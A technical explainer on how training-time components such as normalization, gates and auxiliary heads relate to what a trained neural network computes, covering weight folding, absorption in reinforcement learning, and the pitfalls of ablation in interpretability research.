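# What Neural Network Training Needs and What the Trained Network Uses

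## What a component does in training and what the trained network computes

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The forward pass is the computation that takes an input through the layers to an output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the training program runs a forward pass on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Those slopes together form the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

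θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one). A lower loss is better. After training, the weights stay fixed. Inference means running the forward pass on new inputs with these weights.

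Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure in terms that later work on model internals has largely kept. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

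A transformer block adds to the stream twice, first through an attention layer and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from other tokens' streams into the current token's stream. Which tokens a head draws from depends on how well a "query" vector from the current token matches a "key" vector from each candidate. The MLP passes each token's stream separately through a layer of simple nonlinear units. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", where an MLP combines the two into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these give the probabilities. Matching queries with keys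 ignores word order, so many transformers also add a positional embedding, a vector that depends only on the token's position.

Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, layer normalization (LN) acts on the stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. For a token's vector x it computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

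where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The variant RMSNorm leaves out the centring.

Several parts of a neural network exist largely because training goes badly without them. Here, a training-time component is any part of the architecture or training procedure that is present during learning. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes, whatever weights and operations implement it. Many different sets of weights can implement the same function. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving normalization aside, rotating the residual stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behavior.

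This distinction matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior in terms of its internal parts and steps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires such work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Anyone making such a claim needs to know which parts the behavior depends on and which mainly helped the optimizer during training.

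### Easy to represent, hard to learn

A network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent fails to find, so training can require things that computing the function does not. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A transformer with layer normalization can compute parity with suitable weights, but transformers consistently fail to learn it from examples.

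Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) give a geometric explanation in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. An input string's sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that would change the function's output. For parity, every flip changes the output, so every string of length N has the maximum sensitivity, N. They proved that, for long enough inputs, the weight settings that compute a function with very few strings of sensitivity zero fill a region of zero volume in the space of all settings. Random initialization almost surely misses that region, and in experiments the bias toward insensitive functions persisted after training. The bound also covers trivial functions such as "return the first bit". It does not apply to majority (are there more ones than zeros?), which transformers did learn reliably. Composed functions, where each step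 takes the previous step's result, are also hard to learn. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes them as surprisingly easy to express in a transformer but repeatedly found to be hard to learn by gradient methods.

*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) gives an earlier and more practical case. Ba and Caruana first trained accurate deep networks, then trained shallow networks to reproduce the deep networks' output scores (logits) instead of the original labels. On TIMIT, a speech benchmark, a shallow network with about 12 million parameters misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds when trained on the labels. A shallow network of the same size trained on the logits misidentified 21.6%, slightly better than the 21.9% of a deep network of that size trained on the labels. The shallow architecture could therefore represent a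 function this accurate, but ordinary training had not found it.

Wide shallow networks trained slowly, so Ba and Caruana put an extra linear layer between the input and the nonlinear units. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so after training they could multiply the extra layer's weights into the next layer's and remove the extra layer.

Later work has shown that imitation can make up for missing depth more easily than for missing convolution, the use of one small filter at every position of an image. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used an automated search over training settings to reduce the chance that a network failed because it was poorly trained. Networks trained by imitation never got above 74.3% accuracy without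 convolution. With about 31 million parameters, they reached 87.7% with one convolutional layer and 92.6% with four. The researchers noted that a shallow network's success proves that shallow networks can represent the function, but a failure may only reflect poor training.

In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) replaced the convolutions in ResNet-18, an image classifier, with linear layers one after another. They trained the replacements to match the original's internal activations, then trained the whole network on the task. It reached 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.7% for the original and 40.0% for the same convolution-free network trained directly with equal compute. When they instead matched the activations of a ResNet-18 with random weights, the network still reached 60.9%. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from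 ResNet-18's architecture, and little from what it had learned.

Single units can also matter more during training than in the trained network. In *Nonlinear Advantage*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023) trained a 56-layer image classifier without shortcut connections on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They then made many of its nonlinear units linear during a short further round of training, and accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 54.8%. A new network trained with the same units linear from the start reached 45.3%. The two networks had the same expressive power, so much of the benefit of the nonlinear units must have come early in training. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which is easier.

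### Three questions about a component

It follows that "does the network need this?" runs together three questions:

- Was the component needed to reach these weights?
- Does the trained network depend on it now?
- Has it left a trace, meaning a lasting effect on the weights that remains when the component is no longer there?

The answers can differ even for one component in one architecture. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, built transformers of about 35,000 parameters in which each attention head adds a positional term, g·B, to the usual query–key score between two tokens. B is a learned value for the distance between the tokens, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. A second, content-based term had almost no effect. One task was associative recall, in which the model receives key–value pairs, then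 a key, and must output the matching value.

With learned gates, the network reached 77% accuracy. Setting the gates to zero after training, which switches off the positional term, cut accuracy to about 10%, so the trained network depended on that term. Networks trained with the gates at zero throughout reached only 9%, so the term was also needed for learning. But when Yang and colleagues held the gates at 0.5 for 600 steps, lowered them smoothly to zero over the next 450 and kept training, the network scored 73% with the term switched off, so it had needed the term for only part of training.

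The linear regression task is the reverse case. The model sees examples of a random linear function and predicts its value at a new point. Networks trained without the positional term learned this well, with an error of 0.072. Networks trained with it reached 0.066, and their error rose to 0.130 when the term was switched off. The term was unnecessary for learning the task, but networks trained with it still relied on it. Switching off a component in a trained network is therefore poor evidence about whether training needed it.

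*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) gives an example of a trace in a small recurrent network that stores key–value pairs in a matrix and looks them up later. An extra step, orthogonalization, reconditions the matrix each time the network reads from it. With this step, 9 of 16 training runs learned the task in the allotted 2,000 steps, against 3 of 16 without it. The step helped but wasn't necessary, since plain networks with a constant learning rate and the same computing time succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. It also did little for networks that had already been trained. Adding it to twelve networks stuck at chance did not get any of them to solve the task. When it was removed from nine successful networks, seven still solved the task, though average accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. Phasing the step out late in training avoided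 that loss.

A difference remained in the stored matrix. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the stored pairs from successful networks trained with the extra step and 88% from successful networks trained without it. The step acts only on reading, and in this one-block network its output never feeds back into the matrix, so the difference has to come from the learned weights. Its size is uncertain because Aquino-Michaels had only three successful networks trained without the step to compare, and those were already somewhat less accurate.

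### Four grades of removability

We can judge how much a trained network still depends on a component by what it takes to remove the component and what is lost. The cases fall into four grades.

Some components, such as dropout and learning-rate warmup, are absent at inference by design. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, and warmup starts training with very small steps and then increases their size. Both may still have affected what the trained network computes.

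Some components can be folded exactly. Folding rewrites neighbouring weights so that the network computes the same function without the component. Batch normalization can be folded because it standardizes activations with batch statistics during training but uses fixed numbers at inference. Layer normalization can be only partly folded, because it has to compute the standard deviation σ afresh for every token.

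A third group of components can be removed only if the network is then trained further until its performance recovers. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed GPT-2's normalization operations this way, one at a time, because removing them all at once broke the model beyond repair. Other components cannot be removed without unacceptable drawbacks, at least with the methods tried so far.

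| Grade | What removal takes | Example | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent at inference by design | Nothing | Dropout, learning-rate warmup | Nothing |
| Exactly foldable | Rewriting neighbouring weights once | Batch normalization | Nothing, apart from rounding |
| Removable only with retraining | Deletion in stages, with further training | Layer normalization in GPT-2 | About 0.03 in cross-entropy loss for the largest model, GPT-2 XL (Baroni and colleagues) |
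| Not removable at acceptable cost | No adequate method known | Convolution in CIFAR-10 classifiers | 18 points of accuracy or more (Urban and colleagues) |

The boundary between the last two grades depends on the method and on how much added loss the user can tolerate. Subramaniam and colleagues replaced the attention layers of GPT-2 with recurrent layers, and in their best result perplexity rose from 37.5 to 47.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by about 0.24, far more than it did when GPT-2 XL's normalization was removed. Replacing the layers without the gradual matching gave a perplexity of 119. A perplexity of 47.4 may be tolerable for someone who wants a model that needs less compute, but probably not for someone who wants a faithful stand-in for the original GPT-2.

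Further training after a component is deleted may not fully restore accuracy either. Yang and colleagues switched off the positional term in the recall networks that depended on it and trained them for another 2,550 steps, but accuracy recovered only to 18%. Switching the term off abruptly during training, at the step where the gradual fade would have ended, gave 29% on average, with large differences between runs. The gradual fade gave 73% with the same total number of training steps as the abrupt switch.

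## Components that fold exactly into the trained weights

A component can be folded exactly if it reduces to fixed linear arithmetic after training and sits next to a linear layer.

### Batch normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed the method to speed up training. An image classifier that used it matched its earlier accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Unlike layer normalization, batch normalization takes one unit at a time and looks at its values across all the examples in the batch. It subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain γ and shift β:

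BN(y) = γ(y − μ)/σ + β

At inference, fixed estimates of μ and σ, averaged over many training batches, take the place of the batch's own values. Batch normalization is then just a multiplication and an addition with constants. Suppose that y comes from a linear layer, y = wx + b. Substituting gives

BN(wx + b) = (γw/σ)·x + γ(b − μ)/σ + β

A plain linear layer with weight w′ = γw/σ and bias b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β therefore computes the same output. Most units have many inputs, and the factor γ/σ multiplies every incoming weight, as *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) explains.

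For example, suppose a layer has a weight of 2 and a bias of 1, and the normalization after it has a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 4, a gain of 2 and a shift of 0.5. The folded weight is 2 × 2/4 = 1, and the folded bias is 2 × (1 − 3)/4 + 0.5 = −0.5. For an input of 5, the original layer gives 11, normalization turns this into (11 − 3)/4 = 2, and the gain and shift turn that into 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. The folded layer gives 1 × 5 − 0.5, which is also 4.5.

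Folding works only with frozen statistics. During training, μ and σ depend on the other examples in the batch. If the batch mean were 7 instead of 3, the same input of 5 would give 2.5 and the correct folded bias would be −2.5, so no single folded weight and bias is correct for every batch. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) reports that folding with each batch's own statistics during training makes the folded weights jitter, which lowers the accuracy of models that store weights at low precision.

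Treating the statistics as constants too early also breaks the optimization. Ioffe and Szegedy give the example of a layer that adds a learned bias and then subtracts the mean. If the gradient calculation omits the mean's dependence on the bias, each step may raise the bias, but the mean rises by the same amount and the output does not change. The bias grows without limit while the loss stays the same. In their early experiments, models diverged when the normalization was computed outside the gradient step. The usual arrangement, described in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), keeps batch normalization as a separate operation in the training program and puts only the folded weights in the inference program.

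Folding is exact in ordinary arithmetic, apart from rounding, but very coarse rounding can make it less accurate. *Memory-Driven Mixed Low Precision Quantization For Enabling Deep Network Inference On Microcontrollers* (2019) warns that folding can itself reduce accuracy when weights have fewer than 8 bits and a whole layer shares one scale, because folding changes the range of the weights. A unit with a small σ gets large folded weights, and a scale wide enough for them leaves few distinct values for the other units' weights.

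### The parts of layer normalization that fold

Three of layer normalization's four steps (the centring, the gain and the shift) fold into the trained weights. The *further comments* for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, give the algebra for each step.

The gain and shift fold forwards, into the next linear layer. Write x̂ for the vector after centring and division, and let the next layer have weight matrix W and bias B. Then

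W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + B = (W·diag(γ))·x̂ + (Wβ + B)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new weight matrix is W with each column multiplied by one entry of γ, and the new bias is Wβ + B.

Layer normalization's centring step can be folded into the earlier layers that write to the residual stream. Subtracting the mean from a vector with n entries is a fixed linear map, P = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of all ones. The stream is the sum of the embeddings and the layers' outputs, so if each of these has a mean of zero, the stream does too. Centring every embedding and output bias, and replacing every output matrix W with PW, guarantees this. These changes don't affect GPT-2's output, because everything that reads from the stream first subtracts the mean. Layer normalization then becomes RMSNorm. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows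 this equivalence for transformers that normalize the input to each layer.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, worked out when the same trick is possible in other networks. Their algorithm starts at a normalization layer and traces its input back through the network. If it reaches a linear layer, centring that layer's weights is enough. At a sum, it checks every branch, and it can continue past a multiplication by a single number. A nonlinear operation such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, generally prevents the fold because its output need not have a mean of zero. The researchers found that the centring can be folded for most layer normalizations in widely used architectures. Folding it made inference 2% to 12% faster without changing any prediction.

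Division by σ can't be folded in the same way, because σ is computed from the token itself. The vector (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so centring and division give (−1, 1). The vector (2, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and it also gives (−1, 1). Doubling the input to a linear map doubles its output, so no fixed matrix can do the same job. Baroni and colleagues had to retrain GPT-2 to work with a fixed number in place of σ. Once the divisor is fixed, it folds like the rest. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) also found this for networks that phase out normalization during training.

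After folding, all that remains of layer normalization is one number per token, 1/σ(x), which multiplies everything a layer reads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that this factor cannot change which of the connections into a given layer is strongest, because it scales them all equally. It does change the strength of a path through several layers, by a different amount for each input.

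Anyone who reads a model's weights should check whether the software has already folded them. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), TransformerLens used to fold layer normalization by default when it loaded a model. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding. The folded and original weights compute the same function but have different entries.

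### Weight normalization and parallel branches

Weight normalization folds even more easily, because it never looks at the data. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, wrote each unit's weight vector w as a length g and a direction v:

w = g·v/‖v‖

Training adjusts g and v. Afterwards, a programmer computes w once and discards g and v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and g = 10, then w = (6, 8).

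The vector v = (6, 8) would give the same w, and so the same function, but the network would learn more slowly. The gradient for v is the gradient for w multiplied by g/‖v‖, with the part that points along w removed. Doubling v halves that gradient, and a given change in v turns the longer vector only half as far, so a gradient step on v changes w's direction only a quarter as much. Under plain gradient descent, every step on v is at right angles to v, so v can only get longer. Salimans and Kingma found that this growth makes training less sensitive to the learning rate.

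In Salimans and Kingma's CIFAR-10 experiment, the benefit of weight normalization was almost entirely faster training. The network with weight normalization ended with a test error of 8.46%, compared with 8.43% for ordinary weights. Batch normalization reached 8.05%, and they suggested that the noise from its batch statistics may help networks generalize.

A component can also make a large difference to the final accuracy and still fold completely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RepVGG*, trained image classifiers in which each block passes its input through three parallel branches and adds the results. One branch is a convolution with a 3×3 filter, one is a convolution with a 1×1 filter, and one passes the input on unchanged. Each branch has its own batch normalization. After training, Ding and colleagues fold the three batch normalizations and merge the branches into a single 3×3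 convolution:

W = W₃ + pad(W₁) + pad(W₀), b = b₃ + b₁ + b₀

Here W₃, W₁ and W₀ are the branches' filters after folding, and pad() puts a 1×1 filter in the centre of a 3×3 filter that is otherwise zero. The unchanged branch counts as a 1×1 filter that copies each channel to itself, scaled by its batch normalization. If the three branches contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 to the same central weight, the merged weight is 1.2.

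On ImageNet, a network trained with all three branches reached 75.14% accuracy, while the same network trained with only the 3×3 branch reached 72.39%. After merging, both had exactly the same structure, so the 2.75-point difference must have come from training. Much of the gain depended on the batch normalization inside each branch. When Ding and colleagues instead used a single batch normalization after adding the branches together, the branches amounted to one linear map even during training, and accuracy fell to 73.52%.

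Only linear branches merge in this way. Adding a ReLU inside each branch raised accuracy further, to 75.69%, but the branches could no longer be merged into one convolution. This restriction lowers accuracy in deep networks. In *RMNet*, Meng, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained a 133-layer RepVGG network on CIFAR-100 and got 41.4% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for a ResNet of the same depth, whose shortcuts skip over nonlinear units. They used a different rewriting to remove such shortcuts without changing the network's output.

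### When training empties a component by itself

In all these cases someone does the algebra after training. Gradient descent can sometimes reach the same result by itself, moving a component's contribution into the neighbouring weights until the component can be deleted. In *Action Shaping*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards.

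The network that chooses actions, the actor, has a trunk of two hidden layers that turns the current state into a vector of features, z. A linear base head turns the features into an action, μ = W_μz + b_μ. Chen and colleagues added a second linear head on the same features, h = W_hz + b_h, and a single learnable number α, the gate. During training the actor uses

action = f(μ + αh)

where f keeps the action within its allowed range. The product αh is the offset that the extra head adds. The extra head starts at zero and the gate starts at a random value between −0.01 and 0.01. Nothing in the training procedure penalizes the gate or lowers it on a schedule. At the end, Chen and colleagues delete the extra head and use the base head alone.

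They could have merged the two heads by hand, because

μ + αh = (W_μ + αW_h)z + (b_μ + αb_h)

They left the base head unchanged, so the extra head can be deleted without loss only if training has already moved the offset into the base head, which they call absorption.

Chen and colleagues trained actors on 20 simulated control tasks with two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC. In both, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise that estimate. The gate typically opened early in training and then closed again. To measure the effect of removing the extra head, they ran the same actor with and without it and compared the rewards, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best average result on that task. Removing the head lowered the score by 0.006 for TD3 and 0.001 for SAC, measured by the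 interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. In a closer study of six tasks, removing the head when its offset was largest lowered the score by 0.090 for TD3 and 0.045 for SAC, so the head had been contributing to the actor's performance for part of training. TD3 actors trained with the head also scored 0.077 higher than ordinary TD3 actors.

These averages leave out some cases where deleting the head greatly reduced performance. Within a million steps, the offset fell to a tenth of its peak or less on only 7 of the 20 tasks under TD3 and 13 under SAC. On one of the TD3 tasks where it didn't fall that far, balancing a double pendulum, deleting the head reduced performance by 0.95. Chen and colleagues trained those actors for three million steps, and the offset fell to 5.6% of its peak, but deletion still reduced performance by 0.49. The peak had been so large that even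 5.6% of it changed the actions noticeably.

Being able to remove a component with little loss in performance also does not prove that the trained weights absorbed it. Under a third algorithm, PPO, the gate hardly moved from its starting value in 90 of 100 runs. Deleting the head in those runs did not hurt performance because the network had never used it.

#### The flat line and the drift

Chen and colleagues explain absorption by the many ways of dividing the same action between the two heads. For any number λ, one can change the weights as follows:

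W_μ → W_μ − λW_h, b_μ → b_μ − λb_h, α → α + λ

The two changes cancel, so the actor's output and its loss stay the same. For example, if W_μ = 2, W_h = 4 and α = 0.5, the combined weight is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Setting λ to −0.5 gives W_μ = 4 and α = 0, and the combined weight is still 4. The loss is therefore constant along a line of settings, including the one where the gate is closed (α = 0).

An exact gradient has no reason to move the network along a flat line, but noise in the gradient does. Small random changes in the extra head's weights disturb the output in proportion to α, so the loss around the line curves less steeply as the gate closes. At a minimum of the loss, the point with α = 0 is the one where these changes do the least damage. Earlier theory shows that noisy gradient descent tends to drift towards such flatter points. For a simplified case, Chen and colleagues derived the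 speed of the drift when the gate is already small:

dα/dt = −c·α·(mS − Q)/(1 + ‖W_h‖²)

dW_h/dt = −c·W_hΣ

Here m is the number of action dimensions, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the training states, S is the sum of Σ's diagonal entries (the total size of the features), Q is the average squared size of the extra head's output, and c is a positive constant that depends on the step size and the noise. As long as Q is smaller than mS, the gate shrinks exponentially. The head's weights shrink much more slowly, because the gate's rate contains mS, while each direction in the head's weights decays at a rate set by just one part of S. For a small head, the ratio of the two rates is roughly the number of weights in the head.

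Chen and colleagues tested the role of noise in a small simulation with a known target. With exact gradients, the gate kept opening throughout the run. With random batches of 64 examples, it opened to about 0.28 and fell back to 0.20 by the end. When they also added noise to the targets, the offset fell below a tenth of its peak after about 58,000 steps. The full reinforcement learning runs provide weaker evidence. Small batches give noisier gradients, and the gate closed sooner with batches of 64 than with 1,024 in five of six comparisons, but the closing time did not rise steadily with batch size.

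#### Approximation is not enough

The flat line exists only if the base head can reproduce the combined output exactly by changing its own weights. Chen and colleagues tested this condition by varying the heads on the six tasks. The table shows the remaining offset as a fraction of its peak. Where an entry has only one figure, it combines both algorithms.

| Version of the network | Can the base head take over the offset exactly? | Offset remaining at the end | Removal cost |
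|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extra head, linear base head | Yes | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Same, but the extra head sends no gradient to the trunk | Yes | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| Linear extra head with its own separate trunk | No | 0.55 (TD3), 0.68 (SAC) | 0.22 (TD3), 0.55 (SAC) |
| Linear extra head, trunk and base head frozen | No, its weights cannot change | 0.68 (TD3), 0.77 (SAC) | 0.20 (TD3), 0.25 (SAC), interquartile means over 20 tasks |
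| Nonlinear extra head, linear base head | No | 0.58–0.68 (TD3), 0.74–0.83 (SAC) | 0.44–0.78 |
| Linear extra head, nonlinear base head | No | 0.60 (TD3), 0.82 (SAC) | 0.38 (TD3), 0.35 (SAC) |
| Same, with a linear path added to the base head | Yes | 0.012 (median) | −0.0002 (interquartile mean) |

Removing the extra head hurt performance badly when the base was frozen, which is unsurprising because the frozen weights were random and the base head alone could barely do the tasks. The last two rows are more informative. A nonlinear base head with 64 hidden units can approximate a linear offset, but it generally cannot add one to its output exactly, and the gate stayed open. Chen and colleagues then added a linear map from the features to the base head's output, initialized at zero so that each pair of networks computed the same function at the start of training. The remaining offset fell in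 all twelve combinations of task and algorithm, and deleting the extra head no longer hurt performance.

Longer training may not be enough for approximate absorption. When Chen and colleagues trained networks with a nonlinear extra head for three million steps instead of one million, the median offset was still 73% of its peak, and deletion worsened performance by 0.91. They did not run the longer test with a nonlinear base head. In that version, a linear path may also have made the offset easier to learn, but in the simulation its gate stayed open even with enough noise to close the gate of the fully linear version.

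A component can also disappear without being reproduced exactly. Under the strongest noise in the simulation, the contribution of a nonlinear extra head also fell to less than a tenth of its peak in two of three runs. The base head had learned the task without the extra head, and the noise shrank the redundant head. Chen and colleagues did not see this in the reinforcement learning runs with nonlinear extra heads, even after three million steps.

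#### Large weights after the contribution has gone

Because the gate shrinks faster than the head, the head can remain largely intact even after the gate has almost vanished. On the six tasks, the gate's size fell by a median of 98% from its peak. The head's output before multiplication by the gate ended at between 20% and 94% of its peak, and it stayed above half in ten of the twelve combinations. In a separate test of the drift equations, the gate shrank 150 to 228 times as fast as the head's weights, and the head kept at least 92% of its weight norm after three million steps.

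Large weights are therefore poor evidence that a network uses a component. The extra head has large weights, takes the same features as the base head, and produces sizeable outputs, but the product αh shows that almost none of that output reaches the action.

The theory behind these results is narrower than the experiments. The drift equations assume a fixed trunk, a squared-error loss and plain stochastic gradient descent with random noise in the training labels. The actors in the experiments had trainable trunks, learned from a critic that was itself still learning, and used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. The experiments cover only reinforcement learning and components that act directly on the network's output, so it is unclear how far the condition extends to components deep inside a language model. In Yang and colleagues' recall transformers, for example,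 the learned gates did not close by themselves, and the trained networks still depended on the positional term. Nobody has tested whether the rest of those attention heads could have reproduced that term exactly.

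## How to test whether a trained network uses a component

The extra head in *Action Shaping* fed straight into the action, so researchers could measure its contribution directly at the output. Most components sit deeper in a network, and many later layers process their results. To test whether the network uses such a component, researchers change it and measure the effect on the network's output.

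### Ablation

An ablation runs the trained network with one component's output replaced and every weight left as it was. The common methods differ in what they put in its place:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, which gradient descent can find.

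Suppose a component outputs 10 for singular nouns and 12 for plural ones, and a later layer subtracts 11 and uses the result, −1 or +1. Zero ablation gives the later layer −11, far outside the range it received in training. Mean ablation gives it 0, which favours neither answer. Resample ablation gives it −1 or +1, which are both ordinary values but wrong about half the time. All three remove the same information but can do very different amounts of damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

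Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing gives later layers false information. They may process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the network used the component. Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried, so any difference in loss between them comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation never gives a higher loss than the other three, because it replaces the component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, and the loss under resampling is an average of the losses for many constants, which cannot be lower than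 the loss for the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So for a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The true share may be higher, because even the best constant can mislead later layers a little.

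Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

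λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation then gives λ = −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement. Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average, but the dose varies between pairs because the formula divides by Δ, which is close to zero for some pairs. An average over many inputs can therefore mix mild interventions with extreme ones.

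### When ablation overstates use

An intervention can easily produce activations different from those that later layers learned to process in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces the point (r, r). Each coordinate occurs naturally, but the combined point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that three widely used kinds of intervention produced activations that departed from the natural ones in real models.

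Some departures from normal activations are harmless. For example, adding a vector v to the activations does not change the output of the next weight matrix W if Wv = 0. Other departures activate pathways that the network does not normally use. The network's output may then get worse for reasons unrelated to the component, or change as the researcher predicted but through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

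One control is to make an equally large change that is unrelated to what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along the sequence of image patches in a running state. Mean ablation is equivalent to adding the component's mean output minus its actual output to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia's control added the same vector at the same place but shuffled its entries, which kept its length unchanged.

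In the smallest model, ablating one of the 12 attention and Mamba layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, depending on the layer. Using the shuffled vectors instead lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. For the layer with the largest ablation effect, accuracy fell by 1.13 points with ablation and 1.29 points with the shuffled vector. Its rank as the most important layer in an ordinary ablation study would therefore reflect how sensitive the network is at that position.

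The control can detect real dependence. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba layers, ablation and shuffling had significantly different effects in seven of twelve layers, and ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage. Comparing these differences with MambaVision's is a little misleading, though, because a layer whose ablation does only 0.1 points of damage cannot show a large difference. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical difference by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.91 for DeiT-Small, but only 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision and 0.24 for Swin-T, another image transformer without Mamba layers. Since Swin-T's ratio is also low, MambaVision is unusual mainly in how little any single layer matters.

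### When ablation understates use

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the network can do the same job. When the six attention layers in the smallest MambaVision were ablated one at a time, the losses added up to about 3 points. When all six were ablated together, the network lost 20.6 points. With shuffled vectors in all six layers, it lost 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage of the network so that the changes still reinforced one another. Most of the damage from removing the group therefore depended on what the layers computed. Language models can also compensate for missing components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that backup heads in GPT-2 small look unimportant when ablated alone but important once the main heads are gone.

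A component can learn most of a task even if the network can do without it. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) examines fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one case, undoing the fine-tuning of the attention layers' value and output matrices, which determine what each head passes on, lowered accuracy only slightly. But when the fine-tuning was kept in these matrices and undone in the other main components, the model scored 82.2%, compared with 13.6% before fine-tuning and 98.5% for the fully fine-tuned model.

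Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measured directly how well one attention head can stand in for another in the same layer. They call this conditional functional substitutability. For an input x, they first switch off head i and measure how far the model's output moves, D_drop. They then keep head i off, multiply the output of head j by a number α, and choose the α that brings the model's output closest to the original. If D* is the difference that remains, the substitutability is

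S(i→j) = 1 − D*/D_drop

For example, if switching off head i moves the output by 0.010 and the best scaling of head j reduces this to 0.004, then S = 0.6. This means that scaling head j removes 60% of the change caused by switching off head i.

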